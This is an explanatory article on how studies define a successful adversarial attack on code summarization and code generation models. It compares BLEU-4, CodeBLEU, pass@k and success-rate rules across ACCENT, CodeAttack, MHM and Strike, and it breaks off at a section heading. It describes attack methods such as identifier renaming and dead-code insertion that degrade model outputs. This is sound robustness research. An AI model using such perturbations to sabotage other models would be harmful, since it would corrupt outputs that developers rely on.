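# What counts as a successful adversarial attack on code summarization and code generation

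## Why free-form outputs need a success criterion

An adversarial attack on a code model, a neural network trained on large collections of source code, is a small change to the model's input that keeps the input's meaning but makes the output worse. Researchers use these attacks to find out how easily code models go wrong and to collect hard cases for further training. When the model under attack, called the victim model, assigns a label such as "vulnerable" or "not vulnerable", an attack succeeds if the label was right before the change and wrong after it. Summarization models write sentences and generation models write programs instead of labels, so a study of attacks on them needs a success criterion, a rule for deciding whether an altered input counts as a successful attack.

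### The two tasks

In code summarization a function goes in and a short description comes out. Take this Python function:

```python
def f(values):
    best = values[0]
    for v in values:
        if v > best:
            best = v
    return best
```

A good summary of a function might be "returns the largest value in the list". Benchmarks pair each function with a human-written summary, called the reference. For Java, the reference is usually the first sentence of the documentation comment that the developer left above the method. Mastropaolo, Pascarella and colleagues (2023) follow this custom in *On the Robustness of Code Generation Techniques*, their study of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, and warn that such sentences may be of low quality. The reference is also just one developer's wording, so a model's summary can differ from it and still be correct.

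In code generation, by contrast, the model receives a description and writes a program. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) introduced HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 hand-written Python problems. In one problem, the model receives a function header and the description "Return list with elements incremented by 1". A correct completion is `return [i + 1 for i in l]`. The problems have an average of 7.7 unit tests each, which run the program on known inputs and check the results.

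### Adversarial examples and the rule for labels

*Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (Yefet, Alon and Yahav, 2019) describes attacks on code2vec, a model that predicts a method's name from its body. Given a Java method that sorts an array, code2vec predicted "sort" with a probability of 98.54%. Renaming one variable from `array` to `ttypes` changed the prediction to "contains", at 99.97%. Keeping the original names and adding an unused variable, `int upperhexdigits`, changed it to "escape", at 100%. The method still sorts the array after either change. Inputs altered in this way are called adversarial examples, and code that doesn't affect the result, like the unused variable, is called dead code. Both attacks were targeted, meaning that the researchers chose the wrong label beforehand; a non-targeted attack only has to produce some wrong label. Success rates reached 89% for targeted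 attacks and 94% for non-targeted ones.

Prompts for code generation allow other kinds of edits because they are partly in English. In one example from *ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022), InCoder-6B correctly wrote a function that checks whether all the numbers in a list are different. After the researchers reworded the description by machine-translating it into another language and back, the model wrote `!=` instead of `==`, so the function returned the opposite answer. In another example, CodeGen-16B-mono wrote correct code for a function named `remove_lowercase`, but when the researchers changed the name to `removeLowercase`, it wrote code that converted the whole string to lower case. Wang and colleagues choose their edits at random rather than searching for damaging ones, so these are not attacks in the strict sense, but the problem of judging the output is the same.

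For classifiers the standard rule is short. Du, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code*, write it as

$$f(x^{adv}) \neq f(x) = y_{truth}$$

where $f$ is the victim model, $x$ the original code, $x^{adv}$ the altered code and $y_{truth}$ the correct label. The line holds two conditions: the model was right before, and it is wrong now. Du and colleagues add that the altered code must obey the syntax of the language and behave exactly as the original does.

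### Why the rule fails for sentences and programs

Du and colleagues drop the first of these requirements for code summarization because a summarization model has many possible outputs.

One reason is that many different outputs can be correct. "Finds the maximum of a list" is as good a summary of the function above as the reference is. Programs can vary even more, since a loop, a list comprehension and a call to `map` can all add 1 to every element of a list. Chen and colleagues' main objection to scoring programs by their resemblance to a reference is that no such score can account for all the programs that do the same thing as the reference solution. So an output can't be counted as a failure just because it differs from the reference.

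A success criterion is also needed because even a harmless edit to the input often changes the output. Mastropaolo and colleagues took 892 Java methods from open-source projects, paraphrased each description by hand, and asked Copilot to write the method body from both versions. Copilot produced different code in 408 cases, so the failure rate is 46% if any change in output counts as a failure. The rate is much lower if a failure means that the code no longer passes the project's own tests. Of the 112 methods that passed with the original description, 14 failed with the paraphrase, or 12.5%. Another 24 methods passed only with the paraphrase, which brought the total passing to 122.

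A success criterion also has to cover the input. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Michel, Li and colleagues, 2019), a paper on machine translation, proposes that an adversarial example should preserve meaning in the source and destroy it in the output. If the edit changes the meaning of the input, the model ought to answer differently. Automatic edits can cause this problem. When Mastropaolo and colleagues ran the paraphrasing tool PEGASUS on their 892 descriptions, they judged 225 of the results not equivalent to the original. In code, renaming a variable never changes what the program does as long as the new name is not already in use, but it can change what a reader thinks the program is for. If `best` were renamed to `smallest` in the function above, a human skimming it might write the wrong summary too.

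### Four choices

A success criterion for free-form output involves four choices, whether or not a study states them: the quality measure, what it compares the output with, the cut-off, and which inputs are eligible.

Jha and Reddy (2023), in *CodeAttack*, state a criterion that shows the first three separately. An attack must satisfy

$$Q(F(\mathcal{X})) - Q(F(\mathcal{X}_{adv})) \geq \phi$$

where $F$ is the victim model, $Q$ measures the quality of an output, and $\phi$ is the drop that the attacker wants. They use BLEU as $Q$ for summaries and CodeBLEU for programs (definitions of both follow below), and in each case they score the output against the reference. One could keep the formula and swap any of the parts.

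A success criterion can compare the output after the attack with the reference or with the model's output on the unaltered input, and the choice can change whether the attack counts as a success. Suppose the reference is "returns the largest value in the list", and the model wrote "finds the maximum" before the attack and the exact reference sentence after it. The attack has replaced nearly every word of the earlier output, but it has also improved the summary to a perfect match with the reference. Comparing with the earlier output measures stability and treats that output as if it had been right. The reference comparison instead measures agreement with one human, whose sentence may be odd or out of date.

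The cut-off can be a fixed score, a fixed fall or a relative fall. Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models*, use a fixed score. Their attack succeeds when the BLEU-4 of the new summary against the reference is at or below a threshold $\epsilon$, which they set to 0 in line with earlier attacks. Michel and colleagues divide the fall by the model's score before the attack, because easy language pairs start from higher scores and have further to fall, so a larger fall is weak evidence of a more effective attack. When they need a single number, they add this relative fall to the similarity of the original and altered inputs, both on a scale from 0 to 1. They count the attack as a success if the sum exceeds 1, which happens when the output has lost more of its meaning than the input has.

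The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of eligible inputs on which the attack met the criterion. For classifiers, Du and colleagues and Duan and colleagues exclude inputs that the model already gets wrong. For summaries, Duan and colleagues include only inputs whose original summary scored above the threshold, because otherwise a summary that scored zero before the attack would count as a successful attack.

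The table sets out the label rule, one summarization rule and the two readings of the Copilot experiment in these terms.

| Criterion | Quality measure | Compared with | Cut-off | Eligible inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed label (Duan and colleagues) | Predicted label | True label | Any difference | Inputs the model labels correctly |
| Low-scoring summary (Duan and colleagues) | BLEU-4 | Reference summary | 0 | Inputs whose first summary scores above 0 |
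| Changed program (data of Mastropaolo and colleagues) | Text of the code | Copilot's earlier output | Any difference | All 892 methods |
| Lost program (data of Mastropaolo and colleagues) | Unit tests | Results the tests expect | One failed test | The 112 methods that passed before |

Readers can easily forget the success criterion when they see the rates in a table. Du and colleagues report an average ASR of 52.25% on summarization, 24.39% on clone detection (deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing) and 22.62% on vulnerability detection, and they conclude that models are less robust on generation tasks. The summarization figure counts summaries with a BLEU score of 0, while the other two count changed labels. Their conclusion may be right, but some of the gap could come from the different success criteria.

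The criterion also guides the attack. The method of Duan and colleagues tries many edits, keeps those that lower the BLEU-4 score, and stops as soon as the score reaches the threshold. This search finds summaries that share few phrases with the reference, but it doesn't check whether they are wrong.

### BLEU-4

BLEU, the usual measure for summaries, was designed for machine translation. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues proposed it in *BLEU* (2002) as an inexpensive substitute for human judges. It measures how many runs of consecutive words, or n-grams, an output shares with one or more references. BLEU-4 uses runs of one to four words.

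The calculation starts with a precision for each length $n$. Count the n-grams in the output that also occur in the reference, and divide by the number of n-grams in the output. An n-gram earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in the reference, a limit known as clipping. Papineni and colleagues show why with the output "the the the the the the the" and the reference "The cat is on the mat". Every word of the output occurs in the reference, so the plain precision is 7/7. The clipped precision is 2/7. With a single reference,

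$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{g} \min\big(\text{count}_{\text{output}}(g),\ \text{count}_{\text{reference}}(g)\big)}{\sum_{g} \text{count}_{\text{output}}(g)}$$

where $g$ runs over the different n-grams of length $n$ in the output. BLEU-4 is the geometric mean of the four precisions times a brevity penalty $BP$, here on a scale from 0 to 100:

$$\text{BLEU-4} = 100 \cdot BP \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \leq r \end{cases}$$

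with $c$ the length of the output in words and $r$ that of the reference. Without the penalty a model could get high precisions by writing "of the" and stopping there.

Now let the reference be "returns the largest value in the list", and let an attacked model write "returns the smallest value in the list". One word differs. Six of the seven single words match, since "the" occurs twice in both. Of the six word pairs, the two that contain "smallest" fail and four match. Two of the five triples match ("value in the" and "in the list"), and so does one of the four runs of four ("value in the list"). Both sentences have seven words, so the brevity penalty is 1, and

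$$\text{BLEU-4} = 100 \cdot \left(\tfrac{6}{7} \cdot \tfrac{4}{6} \cdot \tfrac{2}{5} \cdot \tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/4} \approx 49.$$

A score of 49 is high, given that the three summarization models Du and colleagues attacked averaged between 15.36 and 18.75 on unaltered code. Yet the summary is wrong, and a developer who trusted it would expect the function to do the opposite of what it does. The attack still counts as a failure under a criterion that requires a BLEU-4 of 0.

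A correct summary can also score 0. "Finds the maximum element of a list" shares only "the" and "list" with the reference, and no two consecutive words. Its precision for word pairs is therefore zero, which makes the whole product zero. The score is then 0 unless the software applies smoothing, a correction that keeps the score positive.

Papineni and colleagues note that BLEU's geometric mean is harsh when any n-gram precision is zero, but they expect this to be extremely rare in a test set of reasonable size. They also say that BLEU only needs to agree with human judgment when averaged over a whole test set, and that scores for individual sentences will often disagree with it, as when a system writes "East Asian economy" and all the references have "economy of East Asia". An attack criterion applies BLEU to one sentence at a time, usually with one reference, and its inventors did not claim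 it would be reliable there.

### CodeBLEU

CodeBLEU scores a program against a reference program as a weighted sum of four parts: ordinary BLEU, a count of matching tokens in which the language's keywords weigh five times as much as other tokens, the share of the reference's syntax sub-trees that the output reproduces, and the share of its data flows, meaning the links that record where each variable's value comes from. With $B$, $K$, $S$ and $D$ for the four parts in that order, each on a scale from 0 to 100, the score is

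$$w_1 B + w_2 K + w_3 S + w_4 D$$

where the weights $w_1$ to $w_4$ add up to 1. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, who proposed the measure, set all four weights to 0.25 in their worked example.

The data-flow part is meant to catch errors like the one in the "smallest value" summary. Ren and colleagues show a function that returns `x` when it should return `y`. Its BLEU score is 95.47 and its syntax tree matches the reference completely, but the data-flow comparison detects the difference. The combined score still measures resemblance, however. In their worked example, the output has a wrong return type, uses a variable before declaring it and lacks a closing brace, so it would not compile, yet it scores 69.73.

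CodeBLEU is also only loosely related to whether Copilot's programs pass tests on real code. In the study by Mastropaolo and colleagues, the median score was about 80 out of 100 for methods that passed their tests and about 40 for those that failed, so the score helps tell them apart. But a quarter of the passing methods scored below 50, and a quarter of the failing ones scored above roughly 60. Any cut-off in that range would reject many methods that pass and accept many that fail. *CodeForge-MA* (2026) uses CodeBLEU only to monitor the stability of training, and reports the share of programs that pass hidden tests as its main result.

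### pass@k

That share is pass@1, a case of pass@k: the probability that at least one of $k$ programs sampled from the model passes all the tests of a task. Code models pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can give a right program once and a wrong one the next time. The obvious way to measure pass@k is to draw $k$ programs for each task and see whether any passes, but Chen and colleagues point out that this estimate can vary a lot from run to run. They draw a larger number $n$ of programs instead (200 in their experiments), count the $c$ programs that pass, and compute

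$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right].$$

The fraction is the probability that $k$ programs, drawn without replacement from the $n$, all come from the $n-c$ failures. One minus that is the probability of at least one success, and the expectation averages it over the tasks. If a model writes 10 programs and 3 pass, pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 0.30, and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. Chen and colleagues show that this formula is unbiased, whereas estimating pass@5 from the pass rate of 0.3 as 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.83, is biased.

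What an attacker has to achieve depends on $k$, the number of programs sampled per problem. Chen and colleagues' model Codex solved 28.8% of the HumanEval problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred. If an attack succeeds when the model fails at $k = 1$, it only has to cause one bad program, whereas at $k = 100$ the altered prompt must make all hundred attempts fail. Robust pass, the variant that Wang and colleagues use, counts a task as solved only if the model succeeds on every altered version of its prompt.

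Tests check what code does, so they don't penalize it for being worded differently from the reference. Copilot wrote one method that removes a listener from a list without first checking that the listener is there. The developers' version checks first, but the removal routine already includes that check, so the two behave the same way. Copilot's method scored 45 on CodeBLEU, which measures similarity to the reference code, but it passed its tests. In another case, the tests were too weak to catch a difference in behavior. Copilot's method passed even though it also shifted the three-dimensional coordinates of a molecule's atoms, which the original does not change.

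## Success as a fall in a similarity score

Researchers can't run tests on a summary, so when they attack summarization models, they usually score the output by its overlap with the reference summary and measure how far the attack lowers that score.

### Method names

Some of the first attacks of this kind were on method-name prediction, the task of code2vec. Researchers also called it "program summarization", since a good name is a very short summary. Yefet and colleagues treated the whole name as one label, so "contains" in place of "sort" was simply wrong. Two later papers, *Generating Adversarial Computer Programs using Optimized Obfuscations* (Srikant, Liu and colleagues, 2021) and *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (Henkel, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2022), score the parts of the name separately. Their measure is F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of the predicted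 parts that occur in the true name) with recall $R$ (the share of the true name's parts that occur in the prediction):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Suppose the true name is `getMaxValue`, with the parts "get", "max" and "value". The prediction `getValue` has a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3, so its F1 is 0.8. `getMinValue` has two of its three parts right and scores 0.67, although it describes the opposite method. `findLargest` scores 0 because it shares no parts with the true name, although it is a fair description.

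Similarity scores give partial credit, so an attack can lower them by a little or a lot. To count successes, a study has to set a minimum fall that qualifies. No threshold is needed if it reports only the average fall over a test set.

### ACCENT's success rate

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Code Comment Generation* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports an average but calls it a success rate. Its attack, ACCENT, renames identifiers, the names programmers give to methods and variables. In one example, the victim model's summary of a Java method matched the reference exactly: "removes a member with the specified name from this object". After ACCENT renamed `remove` to `delete` and `index` to `index1`, the model wrote "deletes a refresh from the specified name (does not exist)".

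For each identifier in a function, ACCENT finds the five identifiers in the dataset that appear in the most similar contexts. It tries each and keeps the one that lowers the summary's BLEU score most. It then ranks the function's identifiers by the size of this fall, weighted by how closely each one relates to the function as a whole, and replaces the top two or three. ACCENT sets no minimum fall, so it produces an altered version of every function, even when the score barely changes.

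Zhou and colleagues evaluate the result with three quantities. The relative degradation $rd$ is the relative fall that Michel and colleagues use, here in BLEU. The valid rate $vr$ is the share of altered functions that compile. The success rate $sr$ is the product of the two:

$$rd = \frac{\text{BLEU}_{\text{before}} - \text{BLEU}_{\text{after}}}{\text{BLEU}_{\text{before}}}, \qquad sr = rd \cdot vr$$

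One of the victim models is an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads its input in sequence. On Java, random renaming cut this model's BLEU by 31.38%, but only 30.82% of the renamed functions compiled. Multiplying the two percentages gives a success rate of 9.67%. All the functions ACCENT altered compile, so its success rate on the same model equals its relative degradation, 63.12%. This means that the average BLEU score fell by 63%, not that the attack worked on 63 functions out of 100, as a reader used to attacks on classifiers would assume. Every summary may have lost about that share of its score, or some may have lost their whole score while others didn't change.

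ACCENT also tests each renaming separately, never in combination. On CSCG Dual, a model trained jointly to summarize and generate code, two renamings lowered BLEU on Java to 8.85, but three lowered it only to 8.95, so adding a third renaming can slightly weaken the attack.

The size of the fall also depends on the score. Besides BLEU, Zhou and colleagues report METEOR, which can also match word stems and synonyms, and ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. They conclude that a graph neural network (GNN), which receives the code's structure as well as its text, is more robust than models that receive only the text. With two renamings on Java, the GNN lost 58% of its BLEU score and the LSTM, a text-only model, lost 63%, which fits that conclusion. But the GNN lost 67% of its METEOR score against the LSTM's 65%, and both lost 54% on ROUGE-L.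 The GNN was more robust than the other two text-only models on all three measures.

### How CodeAttack counts a success

Jha and Reddy's CodeAttack does have a cut-off, the minimum fall $\phi$ in the quality score $Q$. They ran the attack on code translation (between C# and Java), code repair (fixing buggy Java functions) and summarization. The attacker can't see inside the victim model but can see the numerical scores it gives to possible output words. For each input the attack goes as follows:

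1. CodeAttack hides one token of the input at a time, a token being a word or symbol, and measures how much the victim model's output scores change. It ranks the tokens by this change and starts with the most influential.
2. CodeBERT, a language model trained on code, suggests 50 replacements for the token. CodeAttack keeps those of the same kind, so that a keyword replaces a keyword and an identifier an identifier. A replacement may have one operator or bracket more or fewer than the original.
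3. CodeAttack inserts a replacement, runs the victim model, and checks that $Q$ has fallen by at least $\phi$, that the altered code is similar enough to the original (a cosine similarity of at least 0.5), and that no more than 40% of the tokens have changed.
4. The first candidate that passes all three checks counts as a success, and the search ends there. If no replacement for this token passes, CodeAttack leaves one in place and moves to the next token. If it runs out of tokens, the attack has failed.

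None of the three checks involves running or compiling the altered code. Jha and Reddy describe the edits as similar to typing errors, and one of their examples changes the type `byte` to `bytes`. They had three people check the syntax of a sample, and 70% of the altered C# functions, 60% of the Java ones and 76% of the Python ones were correct. Unlike ACCENT's formula, CodeAttack's doesn't lower the success rate for code that doesn't compile, so some of its successes are on broken programs, where a worse summary is easier to excuse.

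Jha and Reddy also state the attacker's goal as an optimization problem, which is to find the permitted change that lowers $Q$ the most. Their algorithm, CodeAttack, instead stops at the first change that lowers $Q$ enough to meet the threshold $\phi$. Suppose a summary starts at a BLEU score of 40 and the search tries three candidates in turn, which lower the score to 34, 25 and 8. An attack that maximized the fall would return the third. CodeAttack returns the first with $\phi$ = 5, a fall of 6 points. With $\phi$ = 10 it returns the second, a fall of 15, and with $\phi$ = 30 the third, a fall of 32.

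The reported mean fall therefore depends partly on $\phi$. A higher $\phi$ requires a larger fall for each success, so it can reduce the number of successes but not increase it, since any input that loses 30 points also meets a cut-off of 5. A mean fall of 9 points may reflect how fragile the model is, or the search may have stopped when it could still have lowered the score further.

### The missing threshold

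Jha and Reddy give the number of candidates, the similarity threshold and the limit on changed tokens, but no value for $\phi$ in the paper or its appendix. They define the success percentage only as the share of successful attacks "as measured by" the fall in $Q$.

Their results suggest that $\phi$ was small. One of the attacks they ran for comparison was TextFooler, which was designed for ordinary English and replaces words with synonyms. When TextFooler attacked CodeBERT's summaries of Java code, BLEU fell by 1.21 points on average and 42.4% of the attacks succeeded. If the failed attacks didn't change the score, the successful ones lowered it by an average of 1.21/0.424, or about 2.9 points. If the failed attacks also lowered it, the successful ones lowered it by less than that. So $\phi$ can't have been much above 3 here, assuming that the same $\phi$ applied to every attack and that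 the reported scores are averages of the scores for individual summaries.

Zhao, Das and Fard (2024) found the same gap when they applied CodeAttack to R, a language for statistics, in *Studying Vulnerable Code Entities in R*. They fine-tuned the model CodeT5 on 32,671 R functions with descriptions and then attacked its summaries. They found little information on BLEUθ, a setting in CodeAttack's program, so they tried three values.

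| BLEUθ | BLEU before | BLEU after | Reported fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.97 | 11.88 | 5.09 |
| 60 | 16.97 | 12.19 | 4.78 |
| 75 | 16.97 | 12.71 | 4.25 |

All three rows use the same model, data and attack, yet the reported fall is a fifth larger when BLEUθ is 50 than when it is 75. It isn't clear that BLEUθ is $\phi$. It could be a ceiling that the new score must stay under. A higher ceiling would let the search stop earlier, which would explain the smaller fall. But most of these summaries must have scored below 50 against the reference before the attack, so a ceiling would only make sense if the program compares the new summary with the model's earlier one. BLEUθ could also be a minimum fall. Few summaries can lose 50 points when the average starting score is 17, and fewer can lose 75, so the mean fall over all inputs might shrink because fewer attacks succeed.

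Zhao and colleagues found smaller falls for R than for PHP, Python and Java, and say the setting or the dataset could be the reason. Their figures for the other three languages, which they describe as reproduced, match Jha and Reddy's to the last decimal, including a fall for PHP that doesn't follow from the scores beside it. The figures are therefore poor evidence that the original results can be reproduced. The paper's main finding, that identifiers are the most vulnerable kind of token in R, relies on counts of successful attacks per token, so it depends on the same unexplained setting.

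### Mean fall and share of successes

Mean fall and success rate can rank the same two attacks differently. For example, with ten summaries and a success cut-off of 5 points, an attack that lowers every score by 6 would have a mean fall of 6 and a success rate of 100%. An attack that lowers two scores by 40 and leaves the other eight unchanged would have a mean fall of 8 and a success rate of 20%.

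The same thing happens in Jha and Reddy's results. In translation from C# to Java, where $Q$ is CodeBLEU, TextFooler lowered CodeBERT's score by 10.71 points and succeeded on 49.2% of inputs. BERT-Attack lowered CodeT5's score by almost the same amount, 10.98 points, but succeeded on 75.83% of inputs. TextFooler lowered GraphCodeBERT's score by 20.29 points but succeeded on only 38.70% of inputs.

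Jha and Reddy don't state which inputs the mean in that last pair of numbers covers. Probably either it covers only successful attacks, or some attacks that missed the cut-off still lowered the score. If the mean covered all inputs and failed attacks changed nothing, each successful attack would have lowered the score by about 52 points on average, which is hard to explain when the starting average was 66.80.

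Their results for summaries of PHP code, scored by BLEU, are as follows.

| Victim model | Attack | BLEU before | BLEU after | Reported fall | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | TextFooler | 20.06 | 14.96 | 5.70 | 64.6% |
| CodeT5 | BERT-Attack | 20.06 | 11.96 | 8.70 | 78.4% |
| CodeT5 | CodeAttack | 20.06 | 11.06 | 9.59 | 82.8% |
| CodeBERT | TextFooler | 19.76 | 14.38 | 5.37 | 61.10% |
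| CodeBERT | BERT-Attack | 19.76 | 11.30 | 8.35 | 56.47% |
| CodeBERT | CodeAttack | 19.76 | 10.88 | 8.87 | 88.32% |
| RoBERTa | TextFooler | 19.06 | 14.06 | 4.99 | 62.60% |
| RoBERTa | BERT-Attack | 19.06 | 11.34 | 7.71 | 60.46% |
| RoBERTa | CodeAttack | 19.06 | 10.98 | 8.08 | 87.51% |

The falls listed for CodeT5 don't match its scores. The table gives the fall from 20.06 to 14.96 as 5.70, but the difference is 5.10, and the other two falls are also about 0.6 too large. The starting score of 20.06 is probably a misprint for 20.66, which would make all three falls correct to within 0.01. The fall for BERT-Attack on CodeBERT is also slightly wrong and should be 8.46 based on the scores. Neither error changes the order of the attacks.

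Which attack looks stronger, and which model looks more vulnerable, can depend on whether one measures the success rate or the average fall in score. On CodeBERT and RoBERTa, BERT-Attack lowers the score more than TextFooler on average but succeeds less often. When CodeAttack altered Java functions, RoBERTa's summaries lost more points than CodeBERT's (4.73 versus 2.96), but the attack succeeded less often on RoBERTa (50.14% versus 73.70%).

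The success rate can change even when the mean fall in score does not. In an earlier version of their paper, Jha and Reddy reported a success rate of 97.1% for BERT-Attack against CodeBERT on translation. The published version has 70.1%, with the same mean fall of 12.36 points.

### Points and percentages

Jha and Reddy state their cut-off in points, but they mix points and percentages when they summarize their results. They report an average fall of around 20% for translation and 10% for repair, and they say that CodeAttack reduces BLEU by almost 50% for summarization. The first two figures are points on the 100-point scale, and the third is a percentage of the starting score. In points, the score fell about as much for summarization as for repair.

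The table below averages CodeAttack's results over the three victim models for each task.

| Task | Quality measure | Fall in points | Fall relative to the starting score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, C# to Java | CodeBLEU | 19.1 | 27% | 95.0% |
| Repair, Java | CodeBLEU | 9.1 | 15% | 99.4% |
| Summarization, PHP | BLEU | 8.9 | about 45% | 86.2% |

Jha and Reddy conclude that translation is easier to attack than repair or summarization, and it does lose the most points. Summarization loses the largest share of its starting score. Repair has the highest attack success rate, although it loses the smallest share of its score. The table allows only limited comparison between tasks, because CodeBLEU and BLEU are different scales and the third victim model is GraphCodeBERT for translation and repair but RoBERTa for summarization. The "almost 50%" figure holds only for some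 of the summaries, since CodeBERT's summaries of Java code lost 17%.

The choice of cut-off matters even more for single outputs. If one summary starts at a BLEU score of 10 and another at 60, a cut-off of 10 points requires the first to fall to 0 but the second only to 50, which may still be a close match with the reference. With a cut-off of 12 points, no attack on the first can succeed. If success instead requires a loss of half the starting score, the first must lose 5 points and the second 30.

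A cut-off in points makes models with low scores look robust, because many of their summaries score too low to fall by that much. If those summaries stay in the denominator, they lower the attack success rate, and the weaker model may appear more robust than the stronger one. A relative cut-off corrects for this but counts small changes in poor summaries as successes. A summary that scores 10 probably shares little with the reference, and changing a word or two might be enough to lose 5 points. A relative drop is also undefined for a summary that starts at 0.

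The relative fall seems better for comparing models with different starting scores. In Zhou and colleagues' results for Java with two renamings, the GNN lost 22.97 points from a starting score of 39.41, and the LSTM lost 22.39 from 35.47. The GNN looks slightly weaker by points lost, but it lost a smaller share of its starting score, about 58% compared with 63% for the LSTM.

A relative fall can be calculated from the average scores before and after an attack, or by averaging the relative falls of the individual summaries. If an attack lowers one summary's score from 10 to 0 and leaves another's at 60, the average score falls from 35 to 30, or by 14%, but the average of the two separate falls, 100% and 0%, is 50%. Zhou and colleagues' percentages follow from the scores for the whole test set, so summaries that scored well before the attack count for more.

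## Success as a BLEU score of zero

Some studies count an attack on a summarization model as successful if the new summary has a BLEU-4 score of 0 against the reference, whatever the score was before. This rule avoids the choice between points and percentages. However, the studies describe a score of 0 in different ways, which affects which attacks count.

### Where the rule comes from

Du and colleagues credit the rule to an earlier comparison of eight code models, *An Extensive Study on Pre-trained Models for Program Understanding and Generation* (Zeng, Tan and colleagues, 2022). To attack the models' summaries of Java functions, Zeng and colleagues renamed local variables and parameters. For each name that can change without affecting what the function does, their algorithm tries several replacements and keeps the most damaging one. It stops once the altered function "can fool the model".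 They don't explain what counts as fooling a model that writes sentences. They report the average BLEU-4 score after each attack, but give neither a success rate nor a rule about a score of 0.

Some of these averages are very low. The simplest attack, which replaces randomly chosen names with random words, lowered CodeBERT's average from 18.72 to 2.30. The average for GraphCodeBERT, a related model that also receives the program's data flow, fell from 19.10 to 1.31. When Zeng and colleagues let the attack try more words for each name, queries to the model rose from about 157 to 762 per function, and GraphCodeBERT's average fell to 0.41. An attack that stopped after a modest fall would have left higher averages, so their code may well have stopped only when the score reached zero, though the paper doesn't mention this.

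Du and colleagues knew that Zhou and colleagues had used the fall in BLEU for ACCENT. Their only stated reasons for preferring the zero rule are their reading of what a zero means and the fact that they follow Zeng and colleagues.

Duan and colleagues still use the rule in 2026 for their attack, Strike, and cite four earlier papers for it. Two of these are odd choices. One introduced CODA, which borrows code from examples with the opposite label. Duan and colleagues themselves say that CODA can't attack summarization models because summaries have no labels. The other introduced ALERT, which renames identifiers. Du and colleagues' overview of earlier attacks lists only classification tasks for ALERT. Du and colleagues' paper is also among the four, and it does state the rule.

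### Five attacks on 4,000 Java functions

Du and colleagues drew 4,000 functions at random from the 10,955 in the Java test set of CodeSearchNet, a collection of functions with their comments. They ran five attacks on three models. The table gives the share of functions on which each attack brought the BLEU-4 score to 0.

| Attack | Changes to the function | CodeBERT | CodeGPT | PLBART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
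| MHM | Random new names, in up to 100 rounds of 30 candidates | 93.80% | 87.11% | 90.76% |
| WIR-Random | Random new names, starting with the identifiers that affect the output most | 79.84% | 52.90% | 62.00% |
| ACCENT | Names from similar contexts | 64.85% | 21.17% | 53.73% |
| ALERT | Names that a language model finds plausible in the context | 48.58% | 23.50% | 54.37% |
| StyleTransfer | Edits to the structure, such as turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop or adding dead code | 29.97% | 6.71% | 14.45% |

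The average of 52.25% therefore covers rates from under 7% to nearly 94%. ACCENT is also stronger here than in its original form, because Du and colleagues gave it 30 candidates per identifier instead of five and did not limit the number of renamings.

MHM queried the summarization models about 580 times per function on average, compared with 53 times for ACCENT, and one summary with a score of 0 is enough for success. But ALERT used even more queries, about 664, and succeeded on only 42% of functions. The freedom to use any name seems to help an attack more than extra queries do. But it also changes the code more, since MHM and WIR-Random produced the code that least resembled the original.

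Du and colleagues then restricted the renaming to one part of the function at a time, with CodeBERT as the victim model. When MHM could change only the method's name and parameters, one renaming was enough for 61.32% of the functions and up to three for 88.81%, close to the 93.80% it reached with no restriction. Three renamings inside other kinds of statement succeeded much less often, from 27.12% in `throw` statements to 35.14% in `for` loops. For WIR-Random, up to three renamings in the method name and parameters succeeded slightly more often than unrestricted renaming (80.81% compared with 79.84%).

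A likely reason is that developers use similar words for a method's name and for the first sentence of its comment. A method called `getLargestValue` gives a model most of the words it needs to match "returns the largest value in the list". After an attack replaces that name with a random word, the model has to infer the purpose from the method's body, and even if it succeeds it may use other words. So the experiment is good evidence that the model relies on names, but weaker evidence that the new summaries are wrong, because a human who had never seen the original name would probably also use different words.

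Du and colleagues used these results to build an attack called BeamAttack. It starts with the parts of the function where renaming works best, works on several partly altered versions at once and, like ALERT, takes its new names from a language model. On the CodeSearchNet functions, it succeeded against CodeBERT 51.46% of the time, compared with 48.58% for ALERT. On a second Java dataset, TL-CodeSum, the rates were 44.23% and 31.87%.

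### Strike

Duan and colleagues combine changes to the structure with renaming. Strike divides a function into blocks and asks a language model, OpenChat-3.5 by default, for ten rewrites of each block. The rewrites come in three kinds, which Strike tries in turn:

1. It inserts one to four lines of dead code that look like a developer's temporary checks.
2. It replaces a loop or condition with an equivalent form.
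3. It changes the order of statements that don't depend on one another.

Strike discards rewrites that don't parse and keeps the five most similar to the original block. It runs the victim model on the altered functions and builds on the version that lowers the BLEU-4 score most. If no version brings the score to 0, Strike renames identifiers. It collects replacement names from programs unlike the function under attack, and for each identifier it tries the 30 names that most resemble the old one.

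Strike succeeded on 89.98% of eligible functions with CodeBERT, 66.31% with CodeGPT and about 64% with CodeT5, an average of 73.51%. On the same three models, ALERT averaged 48.44% and BeamAttack 37.26%, whereas Du and colleagues found that BeamAttack did better than ALERT. Using GPT-5-nano instead of OpenChat-3.5 as the rewriting model lowered Strike's success rate slightly on CodeBERT, to 88.95%, and raised it to 70.97% on CodeGPT.

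Renaming is important to Strike as well. When Duan and colleagues removed the renaming stage, the attack's average success rate against CodeBERT across summarization and two classification tasks fell from 76.95% to 28.89%. Removing all the structural changes instead lowered it only to 63.04%.

### No shared words or no shared run of four

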